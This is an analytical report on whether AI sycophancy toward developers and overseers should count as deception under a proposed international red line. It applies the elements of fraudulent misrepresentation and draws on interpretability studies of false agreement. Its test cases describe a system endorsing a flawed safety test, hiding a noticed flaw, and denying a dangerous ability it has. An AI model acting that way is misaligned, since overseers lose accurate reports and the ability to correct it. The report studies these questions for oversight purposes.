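# Should an AI system's flattery of its developers count as deception under a red line?

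## Sycophancy, red lines and the elements of misrepresentation

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to fit what it says to a person's views or self-image rather than to its best judgment. Chatbots and other systems built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it) often show this tendency toward their users, including the people who build and test them. A system may tell an engineer that a middling design is excellent. It may also agree with someone who thinks a safety test was sound, but point out the test's flaw when asked by someone who expresses no opinion.

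Whether such answers count as deception is now a practical question because some scientists want an international red line against AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. A red line is a prohibition on an AI behavior or use that its supporters consider unacceptable in all circumstances, and breaching it should bring a serious response. The people in charge are the system's developer and its overseers. The developer is the company that builds the system, including the staff who train, test and release it. Overseers are anyone whose job is to check or correct the system, such as an outside auditor or a regulator.

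The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. Its example red lines cover both how people use AI, such as a ban on handing over nuclear launch decisions, and how AI systems behave, such as a ban on copying themselves without human authorization. The campaign cites deceptive behavior in existing systems as a reason for urgency, but its examples don't include a ban on deceiving developers. A 2024 statement by scientists meeting in Beijing does propose such a ban.

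The case for such a ban is that the other bans depend on it. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, developers should have to prove before release that a system will not cross a behavioral red line, since no fine can undo an irreversible loss of human control. Developers get much of that proof by testing and questioning the system. If it misleads them, their evidence that it will not cross the other red lines becomes unreliable.

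The same article calls for definitions precise enough to test. Drafters should identify what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then use cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define this way. "Power-seeking" is hard; for example, it is unclear whether a persuasive answer counts. Deception looks similarly hard to define, with sycophancy somewhere in its grey area.

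### Agreement and praise

Sycophantic agreement means endorsing a person's false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral prompt, which asks the same question without hinting at what the asker believes or wants to hear. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the system thinks. To exclude errors that come from ignorance, the answer "5" counts as sycophantic only if the system can give the correct answer, 6, when nobody has suggested one.

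Praise is sycophantic when it is higher than the system's own neutral assessment supports. It can occur without agreement, since a system can flatter people while correcting them, and a system can also give in to people without praising them.

False agreement and praise can also be changed separately inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) for answers with and without each behavior, and took the difference between the averages as that behavior's "direction". When they added the praise direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, praise became more common and agreement hardly changed. Adding the agreement direction made agreement more common and hardly changed praise, and the results were similar in two other models. So a developer who trains a model out of false agreement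 may find that it still flatters. The study's measure of praise is limited, because it counted all exaggerated praise of the user, deserved or not.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise by subtracting warranted praise from observed praise. Warranted praise depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person, so congratulations on an easy sum suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. By this measure, 12.0% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models have since superseded these.

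Overpraise varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised 41.9% of contributions on moral questions and 0.3% of those on chemistry. Design memos, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the rate for them is probably closer to the rate for moral questions. But these rates measure praise against benchmark scores and human annotators' judgments, not against what the same system says under a neutral prompt. They therefore don't show how often a system contradicts its own assessment.

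### How training on approval produces both

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to write, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's approval as the target. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 106 experts, 88.7% of whom agreed that this kind of training is the primary cause of sycophancy.

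Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mechanism. Human raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The developer then adjusts the system toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. In the idealized case the result has an exact form:

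new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β · r(x, y))

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes. Take a simple case with made-up numbers. Raters choose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it 62% of the time, which under the standard scoring formula is a gap of half a point. Before training, the system agreed with the mistake 20% of the time. At β = 2 it agrees about 40% of the time, and at β = 4 about 65%. A mild preference among raters has become the system's usual answer. (If the system had corrected the mistake every single time beforehand, there would be no agreeing answers for the training to promote, and nothing would change.)

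Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias grows when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as would happen when a developer's staff score replies to their own questions.

They then measured this bias in real reward models. For each prompt containing a user's error, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from ever larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Selecting for approval therefore increases sycophancy only where agreeing answers already score higher on average.

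These experiments tested only agreement, but the formula applies to any behavior. If raters prefer answers that contain compliments, compliments should become more common in the same way. This process doesn't require a plan to mislead anyone. It is consistent with what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links the flattery to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

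### No shared definition

Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% said sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less on what it is. When they rated 24 descriptions of AI behavior from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), differences between the behaviors explained only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between raters and from noise. Dropping a correct answer after the user pushes back scored highest. Unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74, while a deferential tone scored 0.21. Open forms of agreement and praise are therefore fairly widely accepted as sycophantic, and the disagreement is mostly about subtler behavior.

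It still has consequences for measurement. Ye and colleagues, who also reviewed 70 papers, cite one benchmark that ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and another that ranks it as the least, so a regulator's verdict on Gemini would depend on the choice of benchmark. They also report that a 2026 taxonomy by Shi and colleagues already classifies sycophancy as deception because users may come away with false beliefs. Most researchers assume nothing about intent and treat sycophancy simply as a pattern in what systems produce.

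Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a tighter test with three conditions, all of them necessary:

1. The user gives a cue, open or implied, about a belief, a preference or a self-image.
2. The answer shifts toward that cue.
3. The shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for example by dropping a correction, a caveat or a relevant alternative.

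In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and says a paper's introduction is surely clear enough for a top conference. An answer passes if it names some strengths and suggests another look, but it fails the third condition if it calls the advisor too cautious and the introduction ready.

Three annotators applied the test to 48 items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.67 on the final verdict but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. That level of agreement is respectable for a pilot study, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty. Li and colleagues also discuss rival views. One is that factual error is a more objective criterion, but they reply that it misses failures to challenge a user's assumptions. Another is that the standard should vary with the setting, and they reply that one boundary can still allow different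 standards in different domains.

The definition is also limited as a test for deception. An answer can meet all three conditions without saying anything false, and meeting them does not depend on what the system would have said under a neutral prompt. The definition identifies bad advice rather well, but identifying deception requires further conditions, which the law of fraud lists.

### The elements of misrepresentation

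Fraudulent misrepresentation, as courts in common-law countries understand it, comes down to five elements for present purposes:

- A false representation: by words, conduct or a misleading silence, the speaker conveys a claim that is not true.
- Scienter: the speaker knows that the claim is false or does not care whether it is true.
- Materiality: a reasonable recipient would treat the claim as important to the decision at hand.
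- Reliance: the recipient acts on the claim because of what it says.
- Harm: the recipient suffers a loss as a result.

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026) illustrates most of these elements. The seller of a car-parts company stated in the sale contract that he knew of no major customer about to cut its orders. He had a letter announcing such a cut, and he removed it from an email to the buyers. They paid $100 million for the company, then put in another $37 million to keep it afloat. The court upheld the findings that his statements were false and that he intended to defraud. Disagreeing with the trial judge, it also held that the buyers were entitled to rely on his word even though they had missed several warning signs. It sent the case back to assess damages.

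Lists of the elements vary. The Delaware Supreme Court does not list materiality separately but requires that the speaker intended to induce the other side to act. Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2021), include both, and add that intending someone to rely on a statement is enough, without proof of intent to deceive. This report groups inducement with scienter because it concerns the speaker's state of mind. According to the UBC Wiki, Canadian courts take their elements from the House of Lords judgment in *Derry v. Peek*, where the test was what the speaker honestly believed. Massachusetts is stricter and treats a speaker as reckless if he could easily have checked the facts but did not, even if he believed what he said.

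No court has tried an AI system for fraud, and this section uses the elements of misrepresentation only as a drafting tool. Anyone drafting a red line has to decide whether to keep, replace or leave out each element. Harm is the most obvious misfit, because a fraud claim requires a loss that has already happened, while a behavioral red line is meant to stop the conduct before release.

### Four test cases

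These invented cases show how the elements of misrepresentation apply. In each, a developer talks to a system that nobody has instructed to flatter.

1. The praised memo. A developer shares a mediocre design memo, mentions having written it, and asks for an opinion. The system calls it excellent. Under a neutral prompt it rates the same memo 5 out of 10.
2. The wrong date. A developer remarks that a well-known research paper came out in 2018. It came out in 2017, and the system gives that year under a neutral prompt, but here it agrees with 2018. Nothing depends on the date.
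3. The flawed safety test. A developer concludes that a test proves a new model safe and asks the system to check the reasoning. The system endorses the conclusion, though it finds the flaw in the test under a neutral prompt. The developer releases the model.
4. The self-assessment. A developer says that the system lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected computer network unaided. The system has the ability, and it agrees that it does not.

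Only the memo involves praise. In the other three cases, the developer makes the claim and the system agrees. The wrong date is the clearest factual error of the four but the least important, while a wrong answer about the safety test or the dangerous ability could lead the developer to put an unsafe system into use. Only in the self-assessment is the false claim about the system that the developer has to judge.

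## Whether praise and agreement make a claim that can be false

Fraud starts with a false representation, and one can argue that flattery never contains one:

1. Only a statement of fact can be a misrepresentation.
2. Praise and agreement are opinions.
3. An opinion is neither true nor false.
4. Even if an opinion could be false, no sensible person takes flattery at face value.

If praise and agreement make no claim that can be false, a ban on deceiving developers would not cover sycophancy, whatever damage it did. Defendants have made versions of this argument in court for more than a century, in cases about vacuum cleaners, dancing lessons and company shares, and have sometimes won.

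### Agreement about facts

Much sycophantic agreement is about facts rather than opinions. Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, a statement is factual if the speaker can determine with certainty whether it is true. A seller who says that a used car has never been in an accident is making a factual statement, while a view on who makes the best pizza is an opinion. By that standard, the wrong date, the flawed safety test and the self-assessment all involve factual statements, since a date, a flaw and an ability can each be checked in principle. A statement can also be indirect, so a bare "yes" to the developer's false claim is itself a false statement, even though the developer said it first.

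Phrasing can turn a statement of fact into a statement of opinion, though. The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), contrasted "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". Someone who says the second admits that they may be wrong, so the statement is true even if the coffee is cold, as long as they thought it was hot. Similarly, a system that answers "I think your test is sound" claims less than one that answers "Your test is sound". A developer could easily get around a red line limited to false statements of fact by training a system to put "I think" in front of every endorsement, so it matters whether opinions can be false too.

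### How an opinion can mislead

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it offered shares to the public, it said in the required filing that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, because the opinion had turned out to be wrong. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement just because it is wrong, but it also described three ways an opinion can mislead.

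A statement of opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion. Suppose a chief executive says she believes that her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market. She has said nothing false if a rival has overtaken them without her knowledge, but her statement is false if she knows that they are only second best, because anyone who states an opinion also asserts that they hold it. State courts take a similar view. The American Law Institute's *Institute in the Courts* (2019) reports that Maine's highest court upheld a fraud verdict against people who had signed a contract that they never meant to perform. The judges noted that a "fact" can include a state of mind.

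An opinion may also contain a false factual claim. If the executive adds that her televisions are the sharpest because they use a patented technology, and they don't use one, her statement is false even if she sincerely admires them. A system's flattery can be false in the same way when it gives reasons. For example, the system might call a memo excellent because it covers every way the design could fail, when the memo skips half of them. This is the easiest kind of false opinion to catch, since an overseer only has to read the memo.

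Finally, the opinion may imply a basis that the speaker lacks. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful expect that it has made some serious legal inquiry and isn't ignoring its own lawyers' contrary advice. Section 539 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, states more generally that listeners who don't know the facts behind an opinion may reasonably take it to imply that the speaker knows enough to justify it, or at least knows nothing incompatible with it. In the Restatement's example, someone selling land commits fraud by giving the opinion that the tenant is "good" while knowing that he rarely pays his rent until someone sues him.

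The flawed safety test fits this last pattern closely. When a developer asks a system to check an argument and it answers that the argument looks sound, the developer will assume that the system worked through the argument and found no fatal flaw. If the system did find the flaw, its answer leads the developer to believe it found none. The answer also misleads if the system agreed without working through the argument, because the developer wrongly believes that it did the check, even though it had no contrary finding to hide.

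### What "I agree" reports

The praised memo is a harder case because no fact settles whether a memo is excellent, and the developer wrote it, so the system knows nothing about its contents that the developer doesn't. But the developer doesn't know the system's assessment, which is what "excellent" conveys when someone has asked for an opinion. If the system thinks much less of the memo than that, "excellent" misreports its view, even if another reader would love the memo. Similarly, a system that says "I agree" is telling the developer that its assessment matches theirs, which can be false even when the subject is purely a matter of taste.

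A developer can learn something from the system's answer even if, as some will object, a language model has no opinions to misreport. The developer wants to know how the memo fares when the system evaluates it, and the flattering answer gives the wrong result. Whether the neutral rating counts as the system's own assessment is a separate question, which depends on evidence about what goes on inside the system.

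The vagueness of praise is a harder problem. People use "excellent" generously with beginners and sparingly with experts, so a system that tells someone "nice work" on a memo it rates 6 out of 10 may only be using a kinder scale. That explanation becomes less plausible as the gap between the praise and the neutral rating widens. It is already rather weak when the system says "excellent" about work it rates 5 out of 10, and it fails completely if the developer asked for a score and got a 9.

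The Supreme Court left a gap that drafters of a red line might not want to copy. The executive is not liable for calling her televisions the best when she thinks they are second best, as long as they are in fact the best, because her insincerity is unlikely to hurt anyone. That makes sense for investors, who care about the televisions. But a developer who asks a system for its opinion of a memo may also care about the system, and an insincere answer misleads them about the system even if the memo is brilliant.

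### Puffery and unequal knowledge

So opinions can be false, and the argument now rests on the claim that nobody takes flattery seriously. Lawyers call vague or exaggerated praise puffery, and courts presume that no reasonable person relies on it. The classic discussion is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *Vulcan Metals Co., Inc. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918).

Simmons, a furniture maker, sold its vacuum cleaner business, with the tools, patents and finished machines, for $75,000. Its representatives praised the cleaner's performance and said that the company had never put it on the market. The cleaner proved to be of little or no value, and there was evidence that several of Simmons's agents in the West had already tried to sell it, mostly without success. The buyers sued for deceit.

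Hand accepted that opinions can be false. "An opinion is a fact, and it may be a very relevant fact," he wrote, and a rule that excuses a knowingly false opinion excuses a knowingly false statement of fact. But he excused the sellers' praise for two reasons. In a sale, neither side usually believes what the seller says about his own opinions, and both sides know it. These buyers had also had every opportunity to test the cleaner, which put them on an equal footing with the sellers. Hand thought a jury should decide on the claim that nobody had tried to sell the machine, however, because it was specific and could well have mattered to someone buying the business.

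Unequal knowledge changes the result because it removes the buyer's protection. Hand gave the example of a chemist's opinion on a compound. Another chemist who has a full chance to examine the compound can judge for himself, but a layman has little to rely on except the first chemist's word. When a listener can reasonably rely on the speaker's opinion, Hand wrote, "it is no excuse to give a false one". He also allowed that the answer might differ between a manufacturer and an ordinary customer.

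A later case comes closer to sycophancy, because the flattery concerned the listener's own ability. Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow in Florida, bought 2,302 hours of dancing lessons for $31,090.45 in less than sixteen months, while the studio kept telling her that she had grace and was improving fast. According to her complaint, she had no aptitude and had trouble hearing the beat. The studio replied that its praise was sales talk. Judge Pierce (1968), in *Vokes v. Arthur Murray, Inc.*, answered that a statement that would be opinion between equals may be a statement of fact when the speaker has superior knowledge, and that the studio presumably knew better than Vokes whether she could dance.

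That decision only let her case go ahead, on the assumption that her allegations were true. An Illinois court reached the opposite conclusion five years later in *Parker v. Arthur Murray, Inc.*, holding that telling a customer he had great potential as a dancer was not factual enough to support a fraud claim. Praise of a listener's talents is therefore a borderline case of what courts will treat as a representation of fact.

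A developer and an AI system arguably meet as equals. Developers know that language models flatter, and they can repeat a question under a neutral prompt within seconds, which is easier than a buyer testing a vacuum cleaner. But the developer and the system aren't bargaining. Buyers discount a seller's praise because the seller gains from the sale, and under the Restatement, whether listeners believe the speaker has such an adverse interest bears on how they may understand an opinion. A developer who asks a system to check a piece of work usually wants a second judgment and has less reason to expect a sales pitch.

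The gap in knowledge also varies by case. Anyone can look up the date of a paper, and the author of a memo can reread it. The developer with the flawed safety test doesn't know there is a flaw to look for. In the self-assessment, the system's own performance may be the main evidence of whether it has the dangerous ability, which leaves the developer in roughly the layman's position. So the comparison with sales talk is fairly good for the memo and the date, but poor for the safety test and the self-assessment, where a wrong answer is dangerous.

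Even where the comparison to puffery holds, the flatterer may still have made a claim. Hand accepted that the sellers' praise might be "consciously false", but held that these buyers had no right to treat it as material. The puffery rule is therefore mostly about whether a claim was important enough to act on. Only ceremonial praise seems to make no claim at all. A chatbot that opens with "Great question!" probably hasn't evaluated the question, and hardly anyone thinks it has.

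### Do people ignore vague praise?

The puffery rule depends on a guess that people ignore puffery, and judges rarely examine that guess. Osovsky (2016), in *Puffery on the Market*, reviewed 233 federal securities decisions from 2009 to 2013 and found that the courts had not adequately justified their presumption that investors ignore puffery.

Older research on advertising gives reasons to doubt the presumption. In one of the studies that Osovsky describes, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll showed people five commercials, and on average 80.5% of them took in the literal puffed claims. In a later study the same researchers found that people were as likely to believe such claims as factual ones. Another team advertised a coffee as having "no bitterness" and then served a deliberately bitter brew. People who had seen the advertisements were more likely than others to believe that it wasn't bitter,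 even after they had tasted it. (That claim was specific and false, so it is weaker evidence about vague praise.)

Osovsky then ran an experiment on investors, expecting the same result. The 465 participants each divided an imaginary $10,000 among four companies after reading a short announcement from each. The announcements came from real court cases, in versions with and without the statements that judges had dismissed as puffery. One group read four versions with puffery, another read four without it, and two groups read a mix, with the versions swapped between them.

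For three of the companies, puffery made no significant difference. The exception was a firm that turned plastic waste into oil. Its puffed announcement said that Warren Buffett and Bill Gates were interested in investing and that Bill Clinton had agreed to affiliate himself with the company. In the mixed groups, people who read this version invested $2,974 on average, compared with $2,240 for people who read the neutral version. That result is a bit shaky, because neither figure differed significantly from the $2,652 the firm received in the group where no company used puffery.

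On balance, the experiment supports the courts on vague corporate boasting. The statement that did seem to have an effect was a specific claim about named people, which most readers would call a fact. If sycophancy works similarly, "excellent memo" should influence a developer less than "I checked your test and found no errors". But the experiment and the advertising studies tested only how strangers respond when companies praise themselves and their products. People may well be more willing to believe praise of their own work.

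In *On Puffery*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that judges should stop guessing what people believe and excuse a vague claim only when a court cannot realistically evaluate its truth. In her view, regulators already accept that opinions influence people. The US Federal Trade Commission requires paid endorsers to disclose the payment even when they say only that some clothes are cool, which would be pointless if nobody cared about such opinions. The commission has also shown that vague words can have testable meanings. When it asked consumers about general claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% took them to mean that the product was made from recycled materials and 53% that it was biodegradable.

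Tushnet's approach would make flattery harder to excuse in an AI system than in a salesman. An overseer can ask developers what they take "excellent" to mean, and can also have the system rate the same memo a hundred times under a neutral prompt, which is impossible with a human flatterer such as a dancing teacher.

### Silence about a noticed flaw

Suppose the developer of the flawed safety test asks the system only to correct the spelling in the report. The system corrects the spelling without mentioning the flaw. It has neither praised the test nor agreed with it. Under Massachusetts's model jury instructions, people ordinarily have no duty to volunteer information, and failing to mention a fact counts as misrepresentation only if the speaker had a duty to disclose it.

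Once someone speaks on a subject, they must disclose the important facts they know about it. A seller who says a house has a working septic system must also say so if they know it will soon fail. Pierce applied a similar rule to the dancing studio, which had chosen to comment on its pupil's progress and so had to tell the whole truth about it. An AI system could break this rule without saying anything false. Asked what it thinks of the safety test, it might accurately praise the clear write-up and the large sample but leave out the flaw. A developer would reasonably conclude from this half-truth that the test had passed.

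A speaker doesn't have to mention every doubt. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare*, an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knows of a fact that weighs against it, since reasonable people don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. It is misleading if the omitted fact conflicts with a fair reading of the whole statement. A system that finds a test sound on balance can leave out a minor concern about sample size, but not a flaw that invalidates the conclusion.

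Silence alone, as in the spelling example, therefore doesn't count as misrepresentation unless drafters create a duty to speak. A general duty would be unwieldy, because a capable system may notice dozens of small problems in any document, and it would be hard to prove what it had noticed. A duty for systems assigned to check safety work would be easier to defend, because the developer relies on them to raise problems.

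### Flattery meant for other people

A representation also needs a recipient, and a red line against deceiving developers and overseers covers only what reaches them. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Musk extravagantly to users of the social network X, at one point ranking his fitness above that of the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts. Grok was plainly flattering a developer, and some of the praise made comparisons that could be false. But any false beliefs it produced were the public's beliefs about Musk, and it did not mislead xAI's staff about anything they needed to know to oversee it. The case would be different if Musk had asked Grok to assess one of his own engineering decisions and it had praised the decision just as extravagantly.

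Early legal action on sycophancy has also focused on users. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories sent AI companies a letter demanding stronger safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). 9to5Mac's *Apple among companies warned by 42 Attorneys General* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the 13 recipients. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) reports that the officials called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer people against their own interests, and warned that the companies could be liable under existing state law.

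The duties they cited include warning users of risks and not marketing defective products. Neither duty requires proof that a chatbot made a false statement, so the letter leaves open whether flattery is a misrepresentation. The letter defines a sycophantic model, in Fox Rothschild's summary, as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, including by tailoring its responses to exploit human evaluators. Those evaluators are often the people whose ratings a developer uses in training, so the definition comes closer to describing deception of a developer than the rest of the letter does.

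The insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026, but its lawsuit does not raise the question either. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman's distrust of her lawyer, and that she then dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Agreeing with her suspicion is a good example of what researchers call sycophancy. But Nippon's claims are for interference with the settlement, abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. ChatGPT allegedly flattered the woman, not Nippon, so the insurer would have struggled to argue that it had relied on anything the chatbot said.

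### Representations in the four cases

All four test cases contain a representation. In the wrong-date and self-assessment cases, the system states a falsehood outright. In the flawed safety test case, it implies two things by endorsing the developer's conclusion. The first is that the test proves the new model safe. The second, because the developer asked for a check, is that the system knows of nothing that defeats the proof. Both would be false even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

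When a developer asks for an opinion of a memo and the system praises it, the system makes a claim only about its own assessment. The praise counts as a claim because the developer asked for an opinion. If the developer had asked for a spelling check and the system had begun with "Great memo!", it would be hard to say that the system had claimed anything.

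## Whether the system knows better when it agrees

Fraud requires scienter: the speaker must know that the statement is false or not care whether it is true. For AI systems, this is probably the hardest element of misrepresentation to establish. In the wrong-date case, the developer says that a paper came out in 2018 and the system agrees, although it answers 2017 under a neutral prompt. At least three explanations fit:

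- Concealment: the system still treats 2017 as the right year but says 2018.
- Indifference: the system gives whichever year suits the conversation, and the true date has no influence on the answer.
- Persuasion: the system takes the developer's remark as evidence and changes its answer.

A system that agrees with its developer may be concealing a different view, indifferent to whether the claim is true, or persuaded by the developer. The developer reads the same sentence in each case. Only concealment and indifference look like fraud, and few studies of sycophancy were designed to distinguish either from persuasion.

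### What the law asks about the speaker

*Derry v. Peek* (1889) concerned a Plymouth tramway company that had told investors an Act of Parliament gave it the right to use steam power instead of horses. The company also needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later allowed steam only on certain stretches of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit. He lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote.

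Lord Herschell's opinion set out the rule that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He thought recklessness was an instance of lacking belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. The absence of belief is enough because anyone who makes a statement for others to act on also vouches that they believe it.

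Under this rule, a system's agreement is fraudulent if it hides its disagreement or doesn't care whether the claim is true, but not if it has been persuaded. Herschell wrote that someone who is "unreasonably credulous" may deserve blame but does not commit fraud. He also held that motive is irrelevant once fraud is proved. So neither a wish to be kind nor training that rewarded agreement excuses a system for saying what it doesn't believe.

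Credulity is only a limited defense. Herschell noted that if the grounds for a belief are thin enough, a court may conclude that the speaker never held it. Under Massachusetts's stricter rule on recklessness, even a system that believed the developer might be at fault, because it could have compared the developer's date with the one it gives when nobody suggests a date.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of indifference in his essay *On Bullshit*. Stokke and Fallis (2025) explain in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* that a liar believes the statement is false, while a bullshitter speaks without relying on any belief about whether it is true. Frankfurt called this "indifference to how things really are". A bullshitter may know the facts but not consult them before speaking. That seems a natural description of a system whose training rewarded approval, but whether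 it is accurate depends on evidence.

### Deception without consciousness

Words such as "believe" and "care" seem to require a conscious mind, and nobody has shown that a language model has one. Functional definitions of deception avoid the problem by describing what a system does. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a definition from Ward and colleagues (2023), under which a system deceives a person about a claim if three conditions hold:

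1. The system intentionally causes the person's decision or action.
2. The person believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. The system does not believe that the claim is true.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* then adapts this definition to algorithms and drops the word "intentionally". Under its version, an algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false claim but does not operate as though the claim were true. Accepting a claim here means acting as though it is true, which a program can do without any inner experience.

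An overseer can test this by asking the system, after it has agreed to 2018, to draw up a timeline of the field in the same conversation. If the timeline lists the paper under 2017, the system isn't operating as though 2018 were true, and its agreement was deceptive by this definition. If the timeline lists it under 2018, it is more likely that the system was persuaded, although it may just be staying consistent with its earlier answer.

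Concealment clearly meets the third condition. Indifference does too, because the condition requires only that the system lacks the belief, not that it holds the opposite one. Persuasion does not meet it. The functional definition therefore sorts the three explanations as Herschell did, without assuming anything about consciousness.

*AI Deception*, a survey of the field (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, the receiver responds rationally to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the sender. The receiver's belief doesn't have to be false, so insincere praise of a memo could count even if the memo is brilliant. The definition therefore covers the case that the Supreme Court left open for the chief executive and her televisions.

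The requirement that deception benefit the deceiver complicates the case of a system that is indifferent to the truth. Chen and colleagues distinguish bullshit that happens to benefit the system from a learned pattern that reliably does, and they count only the learned pattern as deception. They look for three signs: the signal becomes more common as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. Flattery that developers have reinforced by rewarding approval could well show all three. But the survey also lists all sycophancy as deception, which goes further than its definition allows, because a system that has been persuaded gives the developer a belief it now holds itself.

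*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI deception with earlier attempts to teach apes language, takes a stricter view. It counts a system as deceptive only if the system misleads someone while holding an accurate internal representation of the facts, and it urges researchers who can't show both to be careful with the word. Only concealment clearly passes that test. Whether indifferent flattery is deception therefore depends partly on which definition drafters choose, but none of these definitions covers a system that has honestly changed its answer.

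### What a right answer to a neutral prompt proves

The usual evidence that a system "knew better" is its answer to a neutral prompt. A single right answer could be luck, so Vennemeyer and colleagues put each question to a model 50 times without any hint and kept the question only if at least 80% of the answers were right. The model also had to give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer.

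This filter handles guessing and ignorance well. It doesn't settle whether the model knows better when it agrees with a developer, because the developer's claim is itself new information. Someone might say a meeting is at three, hear from the organizer that it has moved to four, and then say four. They have given two different answers without lying, and even if the organizer was wrong, the second answer was honest. The same could be true of a system that answers 2017 in one conversation and 2018 in another.

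Vennemeyer and colleagues call their filter an operational tool rather than a definition of knowledge, which seems right, because passing it shows only that the system could give the right answer in a slightly different situation. To show scienter, an overseer needs evidence that the system knew better at the moment it agreed. That evidence can come from inside the model or from varying who makes the claim and who sees the answer.

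### False and genuine agreement inside a model

The words "I agree" are honest when a user gets a sum right and false when the user gets it wrong. If a model just had a habit of agreeing, its internal activity might look the same whether the user was right or wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing sycophantic agreement with praise and with genuine agreement, meaning agreement with a true claim.

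They used the difference-in-means directions introduced earlier, each of which is the difference between a model's average activations with and without a behavior. They computed a separate direction at every layer, one of the successive stages in which a model processes text. To score a new answer, they multiplied its activations by the direction, number by number, and added up the results. A useful direction gives higher scores to answers that show the behavior. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the behavior outscores a randomly chosen answer without it. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

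In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, false and genuine agreement looked much the same. On simple arithmetic, the AUROC for telling them apart was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, where the model mostly separated agreement from disagreement, and above 0.97 by layers 20 to 30. The cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout.

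Other models showed the same pattern. In Llama 3.3 70B, the method misclassified 4,213 out of 10,000 false agreements as genuine in early layers, but only 749 in late layers.

Adding the directions back into the activations, called steering, shows how selectively they affect behavior. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement raised its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviors changed by 1.0 point. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points. Steering had much less effect on harder questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's false claim 49.8% of the time without steering. Steering strongly one way lowered that to 45.3%, and steering the other way raised it to 52.7%.

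At first sight, this is good evidence of concealment. Something in the model distinguishes endorsing a falsehood from endorsing a truth, which is hard to explain unless the model has information about which claims are false.

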